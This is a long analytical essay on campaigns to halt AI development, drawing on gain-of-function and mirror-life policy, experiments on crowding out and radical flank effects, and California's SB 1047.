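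The report did not stop others from asking for a halt. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly treat patients by changing cells that children do not inherit, so they would lose little from a halt, and another scandal over edited babies could hurt them badly. But later that year, an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million from investors to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. The company could not run a clinical trial in the United States, because Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications for one.

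The commission's framework did not settle that heritable editing would go ahead. By the end of 2025, five years after the report, no government had approved a clinical use. Thousands of biologists were waiting to use recombinant DNA, while few couples would qualify for embryo editing and many countries already banned the practice.

### Critics of risky virus research take office

*Gain-of-function* research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Supporters hope to learn how a pandemic might start, but critics fear that a laboratory accident could cause one.

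The best evidence for the objection to rule-writing comes from American policy on this research. In 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In 2017 the first Trump administration lifted the pause and sent the riskiest proposals to a review panel instead. The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*. The agencies that funded the research chose which proposals to send to the panel, and it could not stop experiments they did not send.

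Critics of the research concentrated on that weakness. In *Lawmakers Must Pass The Risky Research Review Act*, Nickels and Bhattacharya (2024) called for independent oversight, arguing that NIH and the scientists it funds had a vested interest in such experiments. Jay Bhattacharya, a health economist at Stanford, had also joined the leadership of Biosafety Now, which campaigns for mandatory independent review of all high-risk research on dangerous pathogens. He became director of NIH in 2025.

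That May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a permanent policy was ready. But it gave the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to write the policy, and Bhattacharya's agency could only advise. *Leaked Details of Trump’s Plan to Control Dangerous Virus Research*, an article in the newsletter The Disinformation Chronicle that relies on unnamed sources, reported that two OSTP employees drafted the policy, with contributions from dozens of officials across the government.

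The critics who held office soon found that they did not control the details. In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects, many of them on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. Almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and fierce critic of the research, alleged that the NIH staff who managed virus research had not reported their projects. In August the administration dismissed two critics it had hired to advise NIH, Edward Hammond and Bhattacharya's co-author Bryce Nickels. Nickels told Britschgi that officials had been arguing about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

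The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a microbe spread more easily, helping it evade a vaccine and recreating an extinct one. If a project might fall under the ban, a new review board must first examine it to make sure that it stays outside the ban. These rules on research therefore support a prohibition instead of replacing one.

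The critics got only part of what they had asked for. Their main complaint was that the funding agencies have a conflict of interest, but those agencies will set up the board and receive its recommendations. The board must publish an annual report but can leave out sensitive information. Research critical to national security will be reviewed within 30 days instead of about 90, but it is not automatically exempt. The ban covers only federally funded research. Britschgi points out that a fully independent regulator would need an act of Congress, which the critics had been seeking before they took office.

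It is also unclear how much the policy prohibits. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, thought officials could apply it in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad definitions could shut down research the country needs to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026).

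Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to explain how they would apply the policy, though another passage in it allows 180. In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for researchers, still advised them to watch for NIH's guidance. The projects that NIH has flagged stay suspended until that guidance arrives, so delay prolongs the halt, which is the reverse of its usual effect. But if Ebright is right about the virus projects that staff never reported, delay also lets the most dangerous work continue.

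### Mirror life

A footnote in the policy also prohibits federal funding for *mirror organisms*. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

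In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science*. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should refuse to support the work. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave it up. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that she later attended a conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary.

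Adamala and her colleagues put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to build mirror life. They did not propose a safe way to run a mirror-life laboratory, and they rejected engineered safeguards as a reason to go ahead. Berg's group had also asked for a pause until biologists understood the hazards, but it expected to continue with most of the work.

The American funding ban followed about 19 months later. By comparison, critics of gain-of-function research had campaigned for more than a decade and still struggled to get NIH to list the virus projects it was funding. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so a ban would close no working laboratory and few people would lose their jobs. The source of the warning must have helped too, because nobody could dismiss Adamala as an outsider who did not understand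 the science.

Even so, supporters of this halt have rules to write. Chemists already make mirror-image proteins, which could become drugs that last longer in the body, and the group of 38 did not want to stop them. But a chemist who made a mirror ribosome, the structure that cells use to build proteins, would have taken a large step towards a mirror cell. To decide well which steps to forbid, the people writing the rules need to know how someone would build the organism. Adamala can help them without making mirror life look acceptable, because they have already agreed that nobody should create it.

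## Do weak rules reduce support for stronger ones?

The milder nuclear bills that California's legislature passed in 1976 may have reduced the vote for Proposition 15. Researchers call it *crowding out* when a weak measure lowers support for a stronger one. A single referendum can't show whether this happened, because nobody knows how the same people would have voted without the milder bills. Experimenters can test for crowding out more directly by describing a weak measure to a randomly chosen group, then asking all participants whether they support a stronger one.

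Most of this research concerns environmental policy, and several experiments have found that weaker measures reduce support for stronger ones. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI, so people who want to halt AI development have to extrapolate from studies of pollution and carbon taxes.

### Companies that act before the government does

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials who call for environmental rules react when companies voluntarily restrain their own behaviour. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The result for activists is the most worrying, since one might expect committed people to recognise that a small concession is not enough. But the researchers studied activists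 with the help of Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, whose members may be easier to satisfy than people who march for a ban.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined the programme. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts 15 AI companies that made voluntary commitments to the American government in 2023, none of them in China. If Malhotra and colleagues are right, a pledge that one large developer refuses to sign will calm people less than one that every developer signs.

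*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why voters might drop their demand for a law without having been fooled. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so an industry can prevent a campaign by offering just enough voluntary restraint that the campaign is no longer worth the cost.

Suppose that a strict law would be worth 100 to a campaign's supporters, that they have a 50% chance of winning it, and that the campaign would cost them 30. They expect to gain 50 − 30 = 20, so they campaign. Now the industry adopts voluntary measures worth *v*, which will stay in place whatever happens. The law would add only 100 − *v*, and the expected gain from campaigning falls to

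(100 − *v*)/2 − 30

This reaches zero when *v* is 40, so an industry that offers slightly more than 40 will face no campaign. The supporters get that amount for certain, which is better than the 20 they expected from campaigning. If the campaign cost 45 instead of 30, an offer of just over 10 would be enough, so an industry can make a smaller offer to a poorly funded movement and still avoid a campaign.

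The example assumes that the companies keep their word. If campaigners think the measures have only an even chance of surviving once the pressure ends, an offer that would be worth 40 if kept is worth 20 to them, and they should keep campaigning. Halt advocates have good reason to apply such a discount after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Many of them would also value the measures at close to zero even if they were certain to last. But the industry only has to satisfy the legislators and donors whom PauseAI needs, not PauseAI itself.

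Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies released smaller amounts of toxic chemical waste where membership of conservation groups had grown. They took this growth in membership as a sign that the threat of regulation had grown too. The threat alone can therefore bring about some safeguards, so a movement that campaigns only for a strict law may still get weak safeguards.

Voluntary restraint by companies may help or hurt activists, depending on whether a government could act instead. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models an activist boycott of a company that can choose to restrain itself. When there is no regulator, the option to self-regulate benefits activists who are willing to keep up a costly boycott, but when there is one, it benefits the company, which restrains itself to avoid regulation. This suggests that within Britain, where Parliament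 could ban superintelligence, company promises mostly help the companies. But no regulator can stop developers in every country, so internationally a promise may sometimes be the best that campaigners can get.

### A carbon tax and a painless alternative

The most detailed evidence comes from six experiments that a team of behavioural scientists published in 2019. Participants imagined they were policymakers deciding whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could introduce the tax or do nothing. Others could also introduce a *nudge*, a measure that steers people without forcing or charging them. Here, electricity suppliers would enrol customers in a green energy plan unless they opted out. Participants offered the nudge were less likely to choose the tax, even though they could choose both.

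In later experiments the researchers instead varied which measure participants considered first. The table gives the share who supported the carbon tax.

| Comparison | Participants | Without the nudge, or tax first | With the nudge, or nudge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Tax described as more painful | 399 | 46% | 38% |
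| Painful tax again | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Painful tax with a nudge about pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Tax or nudge first | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Tax or nudge first, repeated | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so participants weren't simply reluctant to introduce two policies at once. Support for the tax fell only when the easier measure addressed the same problem. Three of the smaller drops (from 72% to 63%, 46% to 38% and 70% to 60%) could have been due to chance, but together the experiments show a clear effect of small to moderate size. Considering the tax first did not lower support for the nudge.

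The last experiment matters most to a group considering whether to support a weak rule. When participants considered the nudge first, 60% supported the tax. When they also learned that the nudge would have little effect on total emissions, 72% supported the tax, about as many as when the tax came first. Support for the nudge hardly changed, at 79% compared with 82%. So the researchers could praise the weak measure and keep support for the strong one, as long as they said how little the weak one would do. A halt group could try the same with a rule on incident reports, but not if it had agreed to keep its criticisms confidential.

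The researchers think that people favor a cheap measure because it gives them false hope of avoiding an expensive one. Some of their results fit this explanation. Support for the tax also recovered, to 73%, when participants learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. But making the tax sound more painful did not make crowding out worse. The explanation matters for AI because a ban on superintelligence would not raise anybody's heating bill. If people give up strong measures mainly to save money, they have less reason to give up the ban. They would have more reason to give up a cap that stopped the release of better chatbots next year, since they could notice that loss.

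### From a small request to a large one

Campaigners who favour small steps often cite the *foot-in-the-door* effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. In a 1966 study, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. About 17% of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject.

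Later researchers rarely found such a large effect. In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled the experiments and found a weak effect overall. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of only 0.17 between making the small request and getting agreement to the large one, even under the best conditions. This is roughly equivalent to 59% of people agreeing to the large request after the small one, compared with 42% without it. The effect also depended on the cause being socially worthy and on whether the researchers offered an incentive for the small request. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributed the effect to several processes at once, such as people's wish to be consistent and their view of themselves as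 helpful.

These processes only occur when a person has done something herself. A householder who puts up a small sign may start to see herself as someone who cares about road safety. But a voter whose government passes an AI transparency law hasn't taken any action, and may not have heard of the law. So the research is more useful for recruiting supporters than for predicting public opinion. For example, someone who emails her MP about incident reports might later email about a ban.

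Studies disagree on whether thinking about their own actions makes people less willing to support government policy. The political scientist Seth Werfel (2017) asked some people in Japan to report what they had done to save energy, and they became less willing to support a carbon tax. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) concluded in *Moderating Spillover* that focusing on personal green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Dickens called this area of psychology inconclusive when he assessed weak AI rules, and I think he was right.

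Other research has tested making the large request first, which is closer to what ControlAI did with its bill. People who refuse a large request sometimes grant a smaller one to make up for it. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis, found a small effect on what people said they would do, with a correlation of about 0.13, but no significant effect on what they did. The earlier meta-analysis found that the tactic worked only when the second request came soon after the first, so rejecting a ban in September probably would not make a government more willing to accept a weaker rule the following summer.

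### Laws that create their own supporters

Political scientists who study *policy feedback* look at how a law changes later politics. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell traced how Social Security, the American public pension, turned older people into one of the country's most politically active groups. The 1935 law was modest and left out farm and domestic workers. As Congress extended it, pensioners gained the money and time to take part in politics and a strong reason to do so. Pensioners wrote to Congress in large numbers when politicians threatened to cut their benefits.

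Something similar happened with climate policy, which makes the carbon tax experiments look less discouraging. *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (Meckling and colleagues, 2015) argued that support for renewable energy creates companies that profit from it and then lobby for stricter policies. California made utilities buy more renewable electricity from 2002, raised the requirement several times and later added a carbon market. A five-minute survey can't detect an effect that takes ten years and works through new businesses. But Californians may have wanted both policies from the start.

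The people who benefit from an AI safety law could support stricter regulation but oppose a halt. A law that requires outside testing, for example, will create testing companies, auditors and inspectors. They will want more testing, and some may become effective critics of the AI companies. But they will also need models to test, and a halt would put many of them out of work.

A narrow ban may be a better first step towards a wide one. The United States banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1988, on nearly all domestic flights in 1990 and on international flights to and from the country in 2000. Flight attendants and non-smoking passengers benefited at once, and everybody could see that people still bought tickets. Opinion was already turning against smoking, so the early ban was not the only reason the later ones passed. Partial bans can also weaken pressure for a wider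 ban by satisfying the people who wanted one most, as the treaty that moved nuclear tests underground did. An early ban on AI that automates AI research would probably avoid that problem, because few people would notice a change in their daily lives that might lead them to conclude the danger had passed.

### What the public wants done about AI

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the pollster's own summary, reports similar support for protecting workers.

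Public support for a halt depends on what would stop. In 2023, about 60% of people supported a six-month pause, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026). Yet 69% of likely voters in the Pro-Human AI Declaration's poll wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. Someone can hold both views, since they can want better chatbots and no superintelligence.

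Between those polls, AI companies published many safety promises, and California and New York passed transparency laws. If such measures greatly reduced support for a halt, we might expect a drop between the polls, and there's no obvious sign of one. But the pollsters asked different questions, and AI became far more capable over the same years, so growing fear could have hidden a loss of support caused by the promises.

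The closest thing to a large experiment on AI rules is Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and was either national or international. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-percentage-point advantage over those that put innovation first. The advantage of government over company authority was about a quarter as large, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. When people rated proposals separately, even the less popular kinds scored above the midpoint of the scale.

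Given this result, company rules could reduce support for government ones, since many people who prefer a government rule would apparently tolerate a company one. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test this, which would have required telling some participants that companies had already made promises, then asking whether those participants still wanted a law.

Survey research suggests how a promise might affect public support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support strong regulation, but that this link disappeared when the analysis accounted for how risky they thought AI was. Trust may therefore reduce support for rules by making AI seem less dangerous. But the survey can't establish which came first, and people may instead trust the companies because they see little danger in AI.

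*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment on a different subject, in which people imagined working for a company whose largest model had feelings. Some also read that no safeguards protected the model from suffering. In that group, 60% gave one of the two most negative answers about the project, compared with 34% of those who read nothing about safeguards. Information about safeguards can therefore change whether people want an AI project to go ahead. But these safeguards concerned the model's suffering, which is very different from the public's safety, and the researchers did not ask about a halt.

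### From a survey answer to a vote in Parliament

The carbon tax experiments measured opinions a few minutes after people first read about a nudge, but voters in a real campaign have months to hear the other side. The correction that restored support for the tax was short, and a halt group could repeat something like it in every interview. But companies would also be advertising their safeguards during those months.

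Even a large loss of support may not change the outcome. To cause Proposition 15's defeat, the milder bills would have had to reduce its support by at least 17.5 points, close to the largest drops in the carbon tax experiments. The people in those experiments had all just read about the alternative, while many Californians had probably never heard of the bills. A 15-point drop would reduce the share of people who want to prohibit superintelligence from 69% to 54%, still a majority, but a bill with 55% support would lose its majority.

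Legislators also behave differently from survey participants because they face organised lobbies, party managers and a crowded timetable. Crowding out appeared among the officials whom Malhotra and colleagues studied and among the policy school graduates, about half of whom had worked on public policy, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent it. But in a legislature, a weak bill can block a strong one even if nobody changes their mind. A minister who has just spent a year passing an AI transparency law will be reluctant to start another AI bill, and a survey wouldn't detect this.

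### An experiment that would help to settle it

Researchers could test crowding out on AI fairly cheaply. They would randomly divide a representative sample into five groups and ask everyone whether the government should prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. Before answering, one group would read nothing about existing rules. The others would read about one of the following:

- safety promises that all the leading companies had made
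- a new law that makes companies publish their safety tests
- the same law, with the news that a well-known halt group had helped to write it
- the same law and the same news, with a statement from the group that the law does not make superintelligence safe

Comparing the groups would separate the effect of a weak rule from the effect of a critic's name on it. Campaigners usually have to guess at the two effects combined. To reliably detect a five-point drop in support, from 50% to 45%, by the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, or about 7,800 in all. With 100 people in each group, as in the first carbon tax experiment, they could reliably detect only drops of about 20 points or more.

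Researchers should also give participants a chance to act, such as by emailing their representative, because people often support a policy in a survey but do nothing to help it pass. A second interview a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

An experiment on voters still wouldn't show what legislators do. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, so researchers could send each of them a briefing on a proposed ban and, in a random half of the briefings, describe the safety laws that already exist. They could then count how many legislators in each group asked for a meeting or sponsored a bill. It would take longer to find out whether passing a transparency law makes a legislature less willing to take up more AI bills. Researchers would have to spend several years comparing states that passed such laws with similar states that didn't, and companies may have built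 superintelligence by then.

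## Can some groups negotiate while others refuse?

One group in a movement can sit on the government's panel while another marches outside and demands a halt. Activists call these *inside* and *outside* strategies. People who favour this arrangement expect the marchers to make the negotiators look moderate and give officials a reason to deal with them. They expect the negotiators to turn the marchers' pressure into legal text.

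Movements often divide like this without planning to. EFF bargained over the wiretap law while the ACLU opposed it, and BUND joined the German waste commission while Greenpeace stayed out. It is less clear whether groups can divide the work on purpose, or whether the refusers help.

### A lesson from animal advocacy

Holly Elmore, an American campaigner who had worked in animal advocacy, argued for outside strategies on AI in 2023. She wanted an indefinite global pause on frontier AI. Nearly everyone working on AI safety then used inside strategies, such as doing research at AI companies or quietly advising governments. Elmore thought this had made sense while the public regarded the danger as science fiction, but that ChatGPT had changed people's minds.

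She pointed out that animal advocates used the whole range of tactics. Activists from Direct Action Everywhere broke into factory farms at night, took animals and filmed the conditions. The Humane League held protests and pressed food companies for promises on animal welfare. Companies made these promises more readily when refusing looked worse. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, could praise Tyson Foods for investing in meat grown from cells while the Humane League campaigned against the same company.

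Elmore expected something similar in AI. Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities depend on AI companies for access, but if the public were angry enough, the companies might beg them to run the tests. She thought the campaigners' job was to show legislators that voters wanted a law with a certain purpose, and that other people could draft it. PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament told it she agreed with its concerns but could not act without public support.

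Some advocates have since moved in her direction. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a turn towards protests, hunger strikes and public campaigns over the past two years.

### What a company gets for conceding

The economist Thomas Lyon edited a book about environmental groups called *Good Cop/Bad Cop* (2010), after the police routine in which one officer threatens a suspect and the other offers help. Some environmental groups attack a company, while others offer to work with it. In the late 1980s, for instance, campaigners against toxic waste encouraged people to mail McDonald's foam burger boxes back to the company. In 1990 McDonald's set up a joint task force with the Environmental Defense Fund, a more conciliatory group, and within months announced that it would drop the boxes.

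McDonald's could end that campaign by giving the campaigners what they wanted, but an AI company can't end protests by people who want it to stop training models by agreeing to outside testing. Suppose protests cost a company £10 million a year and the concession would cost £3 million. If the concession ended the protests, the company would be £7 million better off. If the refusers carried on and their protests still cost £8 million, the company would be paying £3 million to save £2 million, so it would do better to concede nothing.

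The company will therefore concede only if it expects the deal to weaken the protests, perhaps by satisfying some of the protesters' supporters. But halt advocates fear that weak rules will reduce pressure in just this way. Refusers could reduce the problem by rewarding a concession without giving up their demand. For example, they could move their protests to a competitor that has not accepted testing. The first company would get some relief, and the campaign for a halt would continue.

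### Do radicals make moderates more popular?

Radical groups can help or harm moderate ones in the same cause, an influence the sociologist Herbert Haines called a *radical flank effect*. In *Radical Flank Effects*, he explains that a group counts as radical or moderate depending on how far outsiders accept its aims, language and tactics as legitimate. A group can therefore come to seem more moderate without changing, if a more militant one joins the cause.

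Haines first studied the effect in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), which examined donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. As parts of the movement became more militant, white donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP rather than abandoning the whole movement. But the donation figures can't establish what caused the increase. Civil rights were constantly in the news, and donors may have had other reasons to give. The causation may also run the other way, with radicals turning to drastic tactics because a moderate group is already attracting the support.

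*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two experiments on Americans. In the first, 1,116 people read about a fictional animal rights group. Depending on the version, the group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals, and its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat lorries and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group and rated their support for it. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used climate groups. Here the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

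The table shows average support for the second, moderate group.

| What people had read about the first group | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both experiments by about a seventh of a standard deviation, a small effect. Radical aims did not reliably raise it in either. PauseAI is closest to the second row, since it makes a drastic demand but marches peacefully. If these results apply to AI, demanding a halt will not by itself make the negotiators more popular. Blocking roads might, but radical tactics greatly reduced support for the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell from 3.94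 to 2.99 out of 7.

The experiments also encouraged people to contrast the groups, by presenting one straight after the other. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. YouGov questioned 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, the researchers' report on the survey. Support rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

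A United Nations climate summit held at the same time could explain some of the rise. The researchers answer that the summit would not explain why support for Friends of the Earth was linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil in particular. This is reasonable, but people who follow the news closely would have heard more about both groups. Becoming more aware of Just Stop Oil was not linked to more support for climate policies, and if anything the link was slightly negative.

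### When radicals do harm

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes the largest experiment, with 8,001 French participants, nearly three times as many as the two American experiments combined. Some read about a peaceful march, others about activists who occupied an office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme protests caused larger drops. The extreme protests also did not benefit a more moderate group.

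Other researchers have found less damage. In two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, extreme protests hurt the activists' image but did not measurably reduce support for the wider cause, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Studies of that size could easily miss a small drop, so they contradict the French result less than they seem to.

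The effect may also depend on the audience and fade quickly. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared Last Generation, which blocked roads, with the school strikers of Fridays for Future. In the month after heavier coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future than would be expected from coverage of the strikers themselves. Comments on left-leaning news sites also became more favourable, while comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable. The gains disappeared over longer periods.

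The choice of target can matter too. Extinction Rebellion, another British climate group, once disrupted rush-hour trains in a mostly working-class area, and videos showed angry scenes between activists and the public. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication sympathetic to protest, wrote that this had probably hurt the group's goals and perhaps the whole British climate movement. A protest about AI that kept nurses from getting to work would run the same risk.

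Nobody seems to have published a similar test of AI protests. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) surveyed people about how to describe AI's dangers, not how they react to activists. The protests have been milder than those in the experiments. PauseAI (2026) reports that more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026 to demand that company heads support a pause. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 December. A hunger striker endangers only himself, so studies of blocked roads and damaged property are of little use in predicting how the public will respond.

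The studies offer modest evidence that militant protesters can make negotiators more popular, at least for a few weeks. None of the studies found that radical tactics increased support for the policy the radicals wanted.

### Should people worried about AI back PauseAI?

This question has divided *effective altruists*, people who try to work out how to do the most good and have funded much of the work on AI safety. Some critics in their online debates think a pause is so unlikely that campaigning for one wastes effort. They prefer rules that are useful by themselves, such as a register of advanced chips. Others reply that such rules achieve little unless somebody has to stop when a test goes badly.

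Critics also say that PauseAI makes everyone concerned about AI look foolish. One critic described its protests as juvenile and said that its members called company leaders evil. When others asked for evidence, he produced a video of protesters chanting that the head of Google DeepMind was "reckless", and conceded that he might have misremembered. His opponents thought the chant was tame for a protest. In the French experiment, more extreme protests did more harm, which suggests they were right not to worry too much about chants.

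A more serious objection concerns groups that demand a halt while offering to negotiate. When such a group proposes a modest rule, such as one on incident reports, its opponents can quote the demand and tell legislators that the rule is the first step towards shutting down the industry. A group that asks only for transparency is harder to attack in this way.

PauseAI's supporters answer that modest proposals meet opposition too. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. The bill would not have paused AI development, but AI companies still fought it and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The following year Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter transparency law. Moderates can cite that law as evidence that patience worked, though radicals can reply that the moderates had to settle for less.

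Groups could divide the work, with one making the demand and another making the offer, but PauseAI does not keep to one role. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes both the London march and a discussion with Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. Benifei thought the Act's code of practice could cover models that companies use only internally, and PauseAI hoped to help him achieve this. Elmore's comparison supports combining the two roles, since the Humane League both protested and bargained. But an AI company that bargains with PauseAI knows that the group's members will protest outside its office again whatever it concedes.

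Elmore worried most that AI would become a partisan issue. She wrote that if Donald Trump adopted the slogan of a pause, his opponents might reject it overnight. She thought a broad coalition was the best protection, but critics doubted that artists angry about copyright and people afraid of extinction would want the same laws.

### Who speaks for the movement, and who gets paid

The arrangement works only if outsiders can tell the groups apart. In September 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, published *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to who was who, which is a sign that many people couldn't tell. Simpson and colleagues warn that if a movement's opponents persuade the public that its radicals and moderates are one group, the benefit to the moderates could shrink or turn into a loss. An AI company with a large advertising budget could try this after any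 protest that went wrong.

Officials can exploit differences between the groups. If several groups offer to speak for people who fear AI, a minister can invite whichever asks for least and announce that he has consulted the movement. If the others protest, he can call them extremists whom even their own side disowns. Competition for the seat makes this worse, because each group can improve its chances by asking for a little less than its rivals.

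Money can also divide the groups. The donors in Haines's study rewarded moderates while other groups did the militant work. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which had organised some of the most dangerous campaigns in the South, lost much of its white support after it took up the slogan "Black Power" in 1966. AI protest groups start with less money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, considers them badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded such a group and so has a reason to say this, but PauseAI reports that it has spent only about $600,000 since 2023. A group with so little money may attack the negotiators simply to show donors why it is needed.

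### What the groups would have to agree on

The most important promise is that the negotiators will never call a halt unreasonable. An official will probably invite them to, since a critic who dismisses the marchers is useful to him. They can answer that they think a halt is justified, or that they haven't made up their minds, and that the reporting deadline should be 24 hours either way. A group that thinks a halt would be a mistake can't make this promise, so it isn't the refusers' partner, though it can still help write good rules.

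Negotiators should be free to criticise tactics. In the American experiments the contrast came from the radicals' tactics, so negotiators have little to gain from attacking their goals. They can condemn a protester who breaks a window and add that his fear of superintelligence is reasonable. Refusers could attack a weak clause without accusing the people who negotiated it of selling out. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* offers climate groups similar advice, suggesting that radicals and moderates emphasise the messages they share.

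The negotiators must also make clear that they speak only for themselves. They can't promise that protests will stop, and they shouldn't accept a concession that depends on that promise. Before the talks begin, the negotiators and the refusers should agree on which clauses would make it harder to halt the technology later, such as one that stops local governments from passing stricter laws. The negotiators should refuse to accept those clauses in any trade. They also need permission to tell the refusers what happens in the meetings, or the refusers won't know when to increase the pressure.

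The groups should write all this down in a form they would be willing to publish. If a journalist discovered a secret agreement, the companies could present it as proof that the moderates were a front for the radicals. A published agreement would show that the two groups are separate, use different methods, and cannot call each other off.

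## What have advocates of an AI halt gained from laws and official consultations?

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI since 2025. The laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Earlier drafts in California and New York also contained conditional halts, but none of them became law. These clauses would have forbidden companies to release, or even to train, a model that was too dangerous.

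### SB 1047, draft by draft

In February 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored it, which in California means that they helped to shape the bill and campaigned for it. None of the three presented the bill as a step towards a halt, and the Center for AI Safety told senators that "continued responsible development" could greatly improve people's lives. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause the year before, was an early supporter.

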